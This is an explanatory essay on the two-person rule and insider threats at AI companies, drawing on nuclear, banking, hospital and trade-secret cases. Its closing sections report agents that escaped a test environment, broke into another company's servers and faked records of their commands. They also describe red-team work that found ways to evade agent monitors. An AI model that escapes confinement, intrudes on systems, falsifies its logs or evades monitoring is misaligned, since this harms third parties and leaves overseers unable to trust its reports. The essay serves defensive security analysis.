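Even so, 10% is too high for a security plan to ignore. Bunn and Sagan describe a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet in 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

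Accomplices can also be coerced. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. They held the families of two managers hostage and forced both men to help. Prosecutors later charged one of them with taking part willingly, but the court acquitted him. A two-person rule protects an employee from blackmail only if the blackmailer can't reach the second person as well. Picking the approver at random also helps here, because a blackmailer then doesn't know in advance whose family to threaten.

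### Two keys in a missile silo

Nuclear forces apply the two-person rule more strictly than almost any company. When a launch order reaches an American Minuteman missile crew, the two officers must first agree that it is genuine by comparing its code with one in a sealed envelope. They keep the envelope in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also has a launch key, and they must turn their keys at the same time in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another launch centre has to do the same before any missile leaves.

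On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer must both agree to the launch, and the weapons officer must confirm it. Some of the keys are in a safe whose combination nobody on board knows until it arrives as part of the launch order. Even if the whole crew conspired to launch without an order, they would lack the combination. Adding more officers would not provide that protection. A company can copy the idea by giving one piece of a key to somebody outside the team that would use the key, ideally in another department.

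The US Air Force also requires both people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. By that standard, a manager who can't read a monitor's code doesn't count as the second person when an engineer asks to change it.

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the proper authority orders its use and never works otherwise, a requirement they call "always/never". Every extra lock helps prevent unauthorised use but adds a way for authorised use to fail. Nuclear forces reduce this conflict by paying for pairs of officers on duty around the clock and for several launch centres, so that losing one does not prevent a launch. Few AI companies would pay to keep pairs of engineers on duty all night. But their problem is easier in one respect, because the two demands mostly apply to different actions. The weights must never leave without permission, and stopping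 a harmful agent must always work.

The launch crew's check is also simpler than most of the checks an AI company needs. The officers decide whether an order is genuine by comparing two codes. They don't judge whether the order is wise, and the two-person rule doesn't extend to the president, who can order a launch alone. Someone who reviews a new prompt has no code to compare it with and has to judge what the prompt will make the agent do. The reliability of missile crews is therefore weak evidence that a second engineer would catch a cleverly disguised change.

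### When more guards mean less security

Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) described three ways adding guards can make a site less secure. The guards may all fail for the same reason, they may shirk and leave the work to each other, or the organisation may feel so well protected that it takes more risks.

The assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi is an example of guards failing together. After death threats in 1984, the authorities posted extra security staff at her residence. The officer in charge of her security later said they were meant to stop an attack from outside. That October, two of her guards killed her. One had protected her for years and the other had recently joined the unit. Both were Sikhs, and in June the government had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. If that operation turned both men against her,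 treating each guard as an independent risk would have badly understated the danger.

A round of layoffs could turn several engineers against an AI company at once. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Layoffs give many people the same grievance in the same week, including people who approve each other's requests. A company's layoffs would therefore be a good time to bring in approvers from a department they don't affect.

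Bunn and Sagan also give examples of people leaving the work to each other. Before the US Army major Nidal Hasan killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of a counter-terrorism task force knew that he had been writing to a foreign extremist. Each office thought the other was monitoring the correspondence, so neither did, and together they provided less protection than one office would have if it had known it was solely responsible.

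At the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee in 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and reached the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. The cameras that could have shown them the cause had been broken for months. Armed guards inside the building heard hammering before dawn and assumed it was construction work. An approver who receives fifty harmless requests a day is in much the same position as those guards. Sending fewer requests may improve the approver's attention more than adding a colleague to share them.

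The people who monitor others also have the best opportunities for abuse. Guards carried out 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Russia, needed only the right to observe: he could search the bureau's internal database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation. An AI company that investigates its staff should therefore keep the case files where the monitor's maintainers and the security analysts can't read them without someone else knowing.

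Y-12 is also a warning for companies that test their approvers with fake bad requests. In 2004 the US Department of Energy's inspector general found that the contractor guarding the site had cheated on mock attacks for years. Its managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target, and had put their best-prepared people on duty. The guards earned "outstanding" scores, and the security force received $2.2 million in bonuses. Fake requests should come without notice, from people who gain nothing from a good result.

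### Bribery games and shared lies

Laboratory experiments can compare how people behave with and without a second approver, because the researchers decide who works alone and who works in a pair. Court records don't allow that comparison. The results of economists' experiments on dual authorization, which they call the "four-eyes principle", are not encouraging.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Schikora compared officials who decided alone in a bribery game with officials who had to decide in pairs. Requiring two people increased corrupt behaviour. The pairs could exchange messages, and Schikora's analysis of these found that arguments about making money crowded out arguments about other people's interests.

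*The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) found a similar effect without a briber. One player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a partner, who then also rolled in private and reported a number. If the two reports matched, each player received that number in euros. If they differed, neither player earned anything. Honest reports would match 16.7% of the time, but the pairs in the experiment reported a match 81.5% of the time.

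People who worked alone, rolling and reporting both numbers, also lied, but pairs reported matches 48% more often. Blatant lying fell when Weisel and Shalvi changed the payments so that the two players no longer gained equally from a match, and it made little difference which player's payment they changed.

These games are weak evidence of whether an engineer would help a colleague steal model weights. The players risked neither their jobs nor prison, the sums were small, and nobody could prove that any particular player had lied. The games more closely resemble minor breaches that benefit a whole team. Suppose two engineers will both get a bonus if a new agent launches on Friday, and one asks the other to approve a prompt that hasn't passed all its tests. Neither feels like a criminal, and each can tell himself that the other saw no problem. In such cases, collusion may be considerably more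 likely than a company would guess from the number of thieves it has caught.

The experiments also suggest that the approver should have no stake in the launch, just as Tirole's supervisor receives a fixed salary. It may also help if approvers record a decision before they discuss the request with the person who made it, since Schikora's pairs talked themselves into taking the money during their discussions.

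### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide evidence about honest approvers who miss mistakes. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. Trained nurses make these checks for real patients, and an error can kill a child.

In *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded how each check took place. A reviewer who didn't know whether the doses had been checked then compared them with the patients' records to find errors.

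The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. In 3,296 cases (92.5%), the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be. Westbrook and colleagues call this a "primed" check. Only 36 doses (1%) received an independent check, in which the second nurse worked out the answer alone. The remaining 231 received an incomplete check or none.

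Where the rules required a check, checking made no statistically significant difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The range is wide partly because few doses went unchecked, so primed checks may still be useful. The study shows that a hospital's staff can comply with a double-check rule over 90% of the time while almost never performing the check that the rule was presumably meant to require.

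For the other 1,577 doses a second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. When they did, the odds of an error were 29% lower, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check they asked for because something seemed difficult. Careful nurses may also ask for more checks and would have made fewer mistakes anyway. The study can't separate these explanations because it only observed what nurses chose to do.

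The wider literature is no more conclusive. *Double Checking the Administration of Medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found too little evidence to support or reject the practice. One study it reviewed measured 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020), a review of 13 studies, reached much the same conclusion.

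In the earlier example of the right to copy the weights, an approver who caught only 29% of bad requests would prevent 26% of abuse instead of 72%. Requiring approval would still be worth about $130,000 a year, against delays that cost $10,000. A mediocre check is easily good enough when the possible loss is this large, but not for a right where the benefit and the cost were already close.

The comparison with nursing has limits. Approvers may catch a smaller share of bad requests than nurses do of wrong doses, because a rogue engineer will make his request look ordinary, while a nurse who draws up the wrong dose isn't trying to hide it. But nurses check doses all day, and an approver who receives two requests a year to copy the weights is likely to look at each one carefully.

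Primed checks are probably common in software too. An engineer who requests a change usually writes a summary of what it does, and a busy reviewer reads the summary first. For a more independent check, a company could show the reviewer the change without the summary, ask what he thinks it does, and then have him compare his answer with the summary. This takes longer, so it makes sense for changes to the monitor but not for every spelling correction.

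### The recorder at OpenAI

Two criminal cases concern insider risks at AI companies. In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. No court has ruled on these allegations.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on September 30, plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI concluded somebody had installed it about two days earlier. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the prosecutors' account, adds that he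 had used a productivity tool to ask about the company's meeting rooms, including their capacities and calendars. On October 5 he allegedly returned and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet and a similar recorder.

OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance. His lawyer later said in a motion for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that the investigation wasn't over. A magistrate judge released him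 on a $1 million bond, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on December 3 that the government was asking to return him to custody.

If the allegations are true, no division of rights over the AI system would have prevented the recording. Two-person approval for the weights does not stop someone from listening to executives talk about them. The permissions that mattered were to enter the room and to see who would be meeting there and when. Least privilege could have limited both, by keeping out people who had no business in the room and by showing most staff only whether it was free. It was also useful to separate the people the cameras filmed from the people who controlled the footage, because an engineer who could delete the recordings would have made the cameras much less effective.

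### The documents that Linwei Ding took from Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, went to trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology from the company's network to his personal Google cloud account. While at Google, he also secretly negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) gives this account of the trial evidence.

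A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August, a federal judge threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction. The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, and did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

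Worryingly, a feeble theft could go on for about a year, roughly as long as the typical fraud in the ACFE's cases. The 2,000 pages average only about six a day over that time, so an alarm for large transfers might well not have gone off. A monitor that added up each person's transfers over several months would have had a better chance of catching it.

Google would have done better to let Ding read documents alone but require a second person to approve any transfer to an outside account. Engineers need to read confidential files every day, and requiring approval each time they open one would stop most work, but they rarely need to put those files in a personal account. Ding's 2024 indictment alleged that he had first pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, so the rule would have to cover everything that leaves the laptop, not just the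 original files.

The indictment also alleged that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his office building to make it look as if he was at work when he was in China. A colleague might do that as a small favour without knowing about stolen documents, and might also approve a file transfer if Ding asked.

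## Who may copy or move model weights

Ding took files that described Google's technology, but someone who copies a model's weights takes the technology itself and can run it on rented computers.

Most companies guard the right to change a file more closely than the right to read it. A bank, for example, lets many clerks look up a balance but only a few change one. With model weights, the right to read needs closer guarding than the right to change, because a company can usually restore a damaged file from a backup but can't recall a stolen copy.

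Few people need to read the weights. Someone who sends a model a prompt uses the weights without receiving them, because the computer that holds them returns only the answer. The company can also withdraw the right to use them this way. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key to models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. One of its strongest models was within reach for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's own account by the security blog rud.is, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody gained access to the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using the copy by cancelling the key.

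### From the ticket to the transfer

Suppose an AI company has trained a model in one data centre and wants to run it in another. An engineer asks to copy the weights there. No one, including the engineer, has standing permission to access them.

| Step | What happens | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ticket | The engineer names the model, the destination and the reason | A written justification |
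| 2. Identity | He touches a hardware security key on a company laptop | A device that a distant thief lacks |
| 3. Approval | A colleague reads the request and agrees to it | **A second person** |
| 4. Access | Software gives him the fewest permissions the job needs, for one hour | A time limit |
| 5. Transfer | The file leaves the building, still encrypted | **A hardware limit** on how fast data can leave |
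| 6. Decryption | A custodian in another department sends a piece of the key to the new site | **A key share** |
| 7. Record | The permissions expire and a log notes the new copy | A log that none of them can edit |

Most of the first four steps appear in October 2024 plans that Anthropic (2026) keeps on a public page about its safety policy. The hardware key and the time limit work mainly against outsiders, such as a hacker who has stolen the engineer's password. The safeguards in bold matter most against a rogue engineer, who already has the laptop, the key and a plausible reason.

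The third step is weaker than it looks if the colleague approves access rather than a particular transfer. The weights of a large model take up several terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, 2 terabytes take 27 minutes to copy, so an hour of access is long enough for the engineer to make the copy he asked for and another for himself. It is safer if the colleague approves one transfer to one address and a program carries it out.

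The key share protects the file after it has left. If the custodian sends her share straight to the machines at the new site, the engineer cannot decrypt a copy he diverts on the way. She should not also approve the ticket, because one corrupt person could then supply both the approval and the key share.

### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced the scale that the industry usually uses for protecting weights. Each of its five security levels corresponds to a stronger attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the leading cyber powers, and level 5 those powers' top-priority operations. A company that claims level 3 is therefore claiming that crime syndicates and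 insiders would fail to steal its weights, which is harder to prove than that it has bought the right equipment.

RAND also advised companies to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Doing so lowers the odds of a rogue insider, as the earlier calculation showed, but everyone who loses access has to ask someone who still has it for help or use tools that don't expose the weights.

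### The SL5 draft standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, work out what level 5 would require. They wrote this first draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consults security staff at AI companies. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

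The design centres on the weight enclave, an isolated network inside a single building. Every computer that works directly on the most sensitive weights belongs in the enclave, whether it trains the model, runs it or examines its inner workings. The enclave sits within a larger network, also disconnected from the internet, where researchers do the rest of their work.

Computers in the enclave run only programs that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody can write new code there and run it immediately. The engineer in the example couldn't type a copy command. He could only start a signed copying program, as in Clark and Wilson's model. A thief may still be able to leak the data by chaining together several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and report that current chips lack a defence against it.

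When an operation on the weights requires dual authorization, one of the two people must be a custodian. The draft sorts every job in a company into five sensitivity levels, and custodians hold the highest. Thiergart and colleagues consider the second person particularly important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as the threat from a sophisticated attacker warrants. They want split keys or approval software to enforce the rule, rather than written policy alone. The draft builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder and advises care in requiring two approvals where safety may depend on an immediate response.

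Each company decides which commands need two people, and it could easily miss one. If it lists "copy the weights" but forgets "change the addresses to which the copying program may send them", a rogue engineer can change the addresses alone and then submit a copy request that looks ordinary.

The draft also applies the two-person rule to rooms. Two authorised people must be present in the protected areas, or Red Zones, at all times. Custodians may enter without an escort, but a custodian must accompany everyone else throughout, including staff only one sensitivity level below. The entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow a colleague in.

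### A limit that colluding approvers cannot lift

If the engineer and the custodian collude, the second approval provides no protection. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add a limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. The limit is built into hardware, so no approval can raise it.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second. A complete copy would take 231 days, no matter how many approvers colluded. The same connection can carry about 16,000 words of text a second, which supports about 330 copies of the model each writing 50 words a second. That may be enough for a small research group but not for a company that runs thousands of agents.

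The method works only while the weights are much larger than the output people need. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the output small by removing the model's written reasoning or summarising results before they leave the enclave.

A thief can also shrink the weights. Storing each number in a quarter of the space usually makes a model somewhat worse, but it would cut the copying time to 58 days, leaving the company less time to notice. If a weekly review of outgoing traffic has a 10% chance of spotting the leak, a 33-week theft has a 3% chance of escaping every review, and an eight-week theft has a 43% chance. A company that relies on a bandwidth limit should set it for the smallest version of the model worth stealing and add up the traffic over months, as Google would have needed to do to catch Ding.

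Under the draft, a company with a good reason to move more data than the hardware limit allows should send an encrypted drive, which bypasses the hardware. Two corrupt custodians could approve a drive and take it. The limit therefore protects against collusion over the network, but the company still has to trust the custodians with drives. Keeping a key share at the receiving site closes much of this gap, provided that neither custodian can get hold of it. The company also shouldn't let the people who approve transfers install or repair the limiting hardware.

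Anthropic also limits outgoing traffic, though with a more modest aim. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes network restrictions that make the theft of several terabytes slower and easier to detect. These are still useful, but an outsider can't tell how many days such a theft would take or who can change the limit. If an administrator can raise it in software, that administrator and one approver are enough to get around it.

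### What companies say about their own staff

Anthropic began arguing for dual authorization well before it published that report. Under what it called "two-party control", nobody would have standing access to the most important systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and have it only for a limited time. The company wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and thought that even young AI companies could do it. Its version is looser than the SL5 draft's, which requires a custodian rather than a coworker.

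By February 2026, according to Anthropic, a second employee had to approve requests for access to the weights. The company nevertheless listed "sophisticated insiders" among the attackers that its protections did not cover. Anthropic defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access, and it classes all other insiders as basic. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, even a thief as disorganised as Ding would count as sophisticated if his job allowed him to request access.

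Anthropic says its security standard for more capable models originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. In May 2025, the company changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state.

A second approval should restrain the people who can request access, though Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop them. It can still reduce abuse by these people. In the earlier example, a second approver prevented 72% of abuse. A company would be foolish to give that up, or to describe it as strong protection when more than a quarter of attempts succeed.

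The exclusion is more worrying if it covers many people. If 200 employees can request access and each has the illustrative 1% chance of being rogue, the chance of at least one rogue insider is 87%, and the chance of two or more is 60%. Two rogues would still have to find each other, but a company with a list that long can't rely much on dishonest employees being rare. The list may also include people outside Anthropic. Its models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and some of those companies' engineers may have access to the machines that process the weights.

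Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It did not change the company's position on insiders. According to rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently met the standard of stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. Both reports list ten main controls on the weights. In February, only the entry on second approvals included a note that Anthropic had removed some content for public safety. In August, the company withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish details that could help thieves, but outsiders therefore can't judge whether the approval rule has exceptions.

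The August report also gives three reasons to expect the problem to grow. Anthropic is adding computers at providers whose security varies, and attackers are gaining better AI tools faster than defenders are improving. As the company makes it harder to misuse its models through the ordinary service, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole than it promises to do itself. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, it recommends that by the time AI can do the work of a company's entire research staff, even malicious insiders with the highest access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive, and security should be roughly at RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally,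 because competitors with weaker protections might then set the pace.

The two-person rule is harder to design if it includes the chief executive, who can pressure an employee to give the second approval. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive can't easily dismiss. Anthropic plans to rely more on observation, by logging all its critical AI development and having AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models. This helps against weight theft only if the search raises an alarm before the copy is complete, which is another reason to slow copying down.

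Other developers have made broader promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of the leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It notes that every developer it covers commits to protecting the weights of its more dangerous models from increasingly sophisticated thieves. That commitment doesn't specify whether the protection covers theft by a company's own engineers. Anthropic's exclusion is less flattering, but it is more informative because it identifies who could still steal the weights.

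The security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it, so the contributions are evidence of interest but not of a plan to build enclaves.

### What the restrictions cost

The strictest rules would most hinder researchers who need the weights themselves, such as those in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a model compute. One of these researchers may try twenty small changes to her code in a day. If she had to wait half an hour for somebody to test and sign each one, she would spend ten hours a day waiting. These delays would slow safety work as well as other research, since interpretability is one way to find out whether a model has learned something dangerous.

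The SL5 draft softens the rule by letting researchers experiment freely with less sensitive models outside the enclave. The researcher could develop her method on a small model and take only the finished program into the enclave. She would need far fewer signatures, though a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. In 2024, Anthropic had planned a milder arrangement, in which researchers would get easy-to-use tools without direct access to the weights. Such a tool could report how strongly a part of the model reacts to a sentence without revealing its weights. It would suit routine measurements better than new ideas, which may need tools that nobody has built yet.

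Training across several sites is a larger problem. When two data centres train one model together, they constantly exchange updates to its weights, and a full set of updates can be as large as the weights. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves in different buildings may not have a direct network connection, and any transfer above the bandwidth limit has to be carried on a drive. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging drives once a day but call the idea speculative. They acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules and ask for evidence on whether a network link could be safe enough. A company that already has computers in several states would have to choose between following the standard and keeping its way of training.

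Staffing the protected areas is expensive too. Keeping two custodians in one area day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine people on 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $1.8 million. In the earlier example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $50 million made the expected loss only $500,000 a year, so the custodians would cost more than they saved even if they prevented every theft.

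If the weights are worth far more, the custodians could pay for themselves. With the same 1% chance, that happens once a theft would cost more than $180 million. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on models that can automate AI research, for which they expect a state to spend up to $1 billion on a single operation. The online shop has no reason to build an enclave for its refund agent's model, but it can afford a second approval and a short access list.

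The escort rule also makes it harder to follow RAND's advice to keep the list short. The draft puts every computer with access to the larger network inside a protected area, including those in researchers' offices. A researcher without the top clearance would need a custodian with her all day. The company could avoid this by giving most of its researchers the top clearance, but hundreds of people could then enter the protected areas without an escort. It would help to let them enter without letting them approve operations on the weights, but the draft uses the same clearance for both.

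Companies can't meet some of the requirements with money alone. They would need chips that prevent the rest of the computer from reading the weights, and such features take years to design. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely employers can monitor their staff. A company could also follow all the technical rules and still hire a spy as a custodian. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a foreign intelligence service and suggest that governments may have to help.

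### Know-how that fits in a conversation

A competitor may not need the weights if it learns how to train a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's earlier scheme to the techniques and design choices that make AI systems better, and lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. Unlike weights, which are stored in a file, this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. Some of it can be revealed by a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen.

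The safeguards on file transfers do little to protect ideas. Hardware that limits transfers to 100 kilobytes a second would make copying the weights take 231 days, but a typed page would get through in a few hundredths of a second. Ideas can also leak without a transfer request for anyone to review, as when a researcher explains one to a friend at dinner or a recorder like the one at OpenAI picks up executives discussing it. An AI researcher who changes employers also takes what she knows with her.

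The scheme proposed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues centres on compartmentalisation. Each researcher learns only what their own work requires, and the company limits the number of places where anyone can find a complete insight, so a single leak reveals less. This restricts what each person may observe, by subject, before anyone tries to take anything, whereas approval rules split the act of taking it between people.

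They propose five levels of protection, matched to five strengths of attacker. The first two mostly extend ordinary security practice, and the third adds formal secrecy classes, separate networks and controls on insiders. At the top two levels, a company may need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. The SL5 draft already includes some of these measures. Its protected areas have soundproofed walls and almost no windows, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned there. These rules only protect what people say at work.

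Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights are worth such measures. Few will be, because researchers improve one another's ideas by discussing them, and a company that stops these discussions loses some of the know-how it wanted to protect. Compartments also make it harder to find a second approver who understands the change under review, and explaining the change to an approver reveals the secret to one more person.

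## Observers who cannot intervene

Compartments and short access lists keep most people from reading secrets, but a company also needs a few observers who can read almost everything, because someone has to notice a theft or a runaway agent before anyone can stop it. They see more than most engineers do, which is a good reason to give them no other rights. Someone else then has to act on what they find.

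### One log entry from start to finish

When the shop's agent pays a $90 refund, the payments system should record the request as it arrives, because an agent's own account of its work can be false. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later investigated. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the agents had learned to fake the records of their commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. The investigators also estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because test machines had reset or runs had ended early. If the shop keeps both records, it can compare them, and it should investigate any discrepancy, such as 40 refunds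 in the agent's transcript but 41 in the payments system.

The entry then moves to a store that accepts new entries but no edits. The store's administrators should have no rights over the agent. To expose tampering, the store can give each entry a fingerprint, which is a number computed from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. Changing the 2:14 payment would then change every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole store could recompute them all, so the shop should send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to its outside accountant every hour, which would leave a thief less than an hour to rewrite the record undetected.

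*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect log entries written before an intruder takes over a machine. The machine seals each entry with a secret key, computes the next key from the old one, and erases the old one, which cannot be recovered from the new key. The intruder can forge entries after the takeover, but a trusted machine that kept the starting key will detect any change to earlier ones.

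Next, the monitor checks the entry and flags it if, for example, the same bank account has already received three refunds that week. A security analyst reads the flagged entry and decides whether the payment looks wrong. He may close the flag but not delete it, and his decision is logged separately so that a colleague can review a random sample of the flags he closed. Otherwise, an analyst who was in on a theft could hide it by calling it a false alarm. If the payment looks wrong, the analyst calls the duty officer, who can stop the agent.

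The engineer and the agent both need to add entries to the log, but neither needs to change one, because they can correct a mistake by adding another entry. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat the software that records and displays agents' work as critical to security, and everything an agent writes as untrusted. Rein notes that agents still seem fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent break-ins left plenty of evidence. That is a reason to move the logs out of agents' reach now, while the logs can still be trusted to show whether the move worked.

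Some deletion is unavoidable because customers may have a legal right to it and storage costs money. The shop can encrypt each customer's text under a separate key and compute the fingerprints from the encrypted version. Destroying a customer's key then makes the text unreadable but leaves the sequence of entries intact. This can't be undone, so destroying a key ahead of schedule should require approval from two people whose own work isn't recorded in the entries.

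### How much the companies watch

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic plans to log its critical AI development and have AI search the logs. It aims to move toward "eyes on everything", with centralised records, by January 1, 2027, a date it kept when it updated the roadmap in October. Since the goal is only to move toward full coverage, Anthropic could meet it with some activity still unrecorded. A central record makes it easier to follow a rogue engineer from one system to another, but it also puts the company's secrets in one place, where a corrupt administrator could read them all.

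According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. They warn that high coverage of one kind of activity can hide gaps in another. In a three-week exercise, Rein and Kaufman found several weaknesses that agents could have used to escape monitoring (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). According to Reuters, OpenAI says it has since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the patches (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026).

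*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) also reports the exercise's estimates of coverage. OpenAI's system could monitor an estimated 99.2% of the internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. For agents that used its stronger models through a general programming interface, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

Even an accurate average can mislead, because anyone who wants to avoid the monitor will choose a route it doesn't cover. OpenAI had good monitoring coverage of Codex, but its monitors of model reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later extended its monitoring requirements to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

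METR had found similar gaps in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitors covered only Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and missed the helper agents that it starts. METR also reliably fooled the monitors with basic tricks, even after warning them about the attack, although Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch more than 80% of bad behaviour in tests.

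How much a monitor catches also depends on what it is allowed to read. In another METR study that Charnock and colleagues cite, the average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% when monitors could see the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. This advantage may not last, since OpenAI found that its Astra model needs written reasoning less than GPT-5.6 did and has more control over what it writes.

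Human reviewers can read only a small part of what the monitors read. Anthropic reports that people review only some of what its systems flag during training, and that it hasn't extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring of agents. Neither statement includes the number of flags per day, but an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones will produce about 1,008 flags, of which eight are real. At three minutes each, reading them all takes 50 hours. If reviewers have 20 hours in total and choose flags at random, they will read about three of the ten harmful actions. Halving the false alarms would help them more than raising the catch rate from 80% to 90%.

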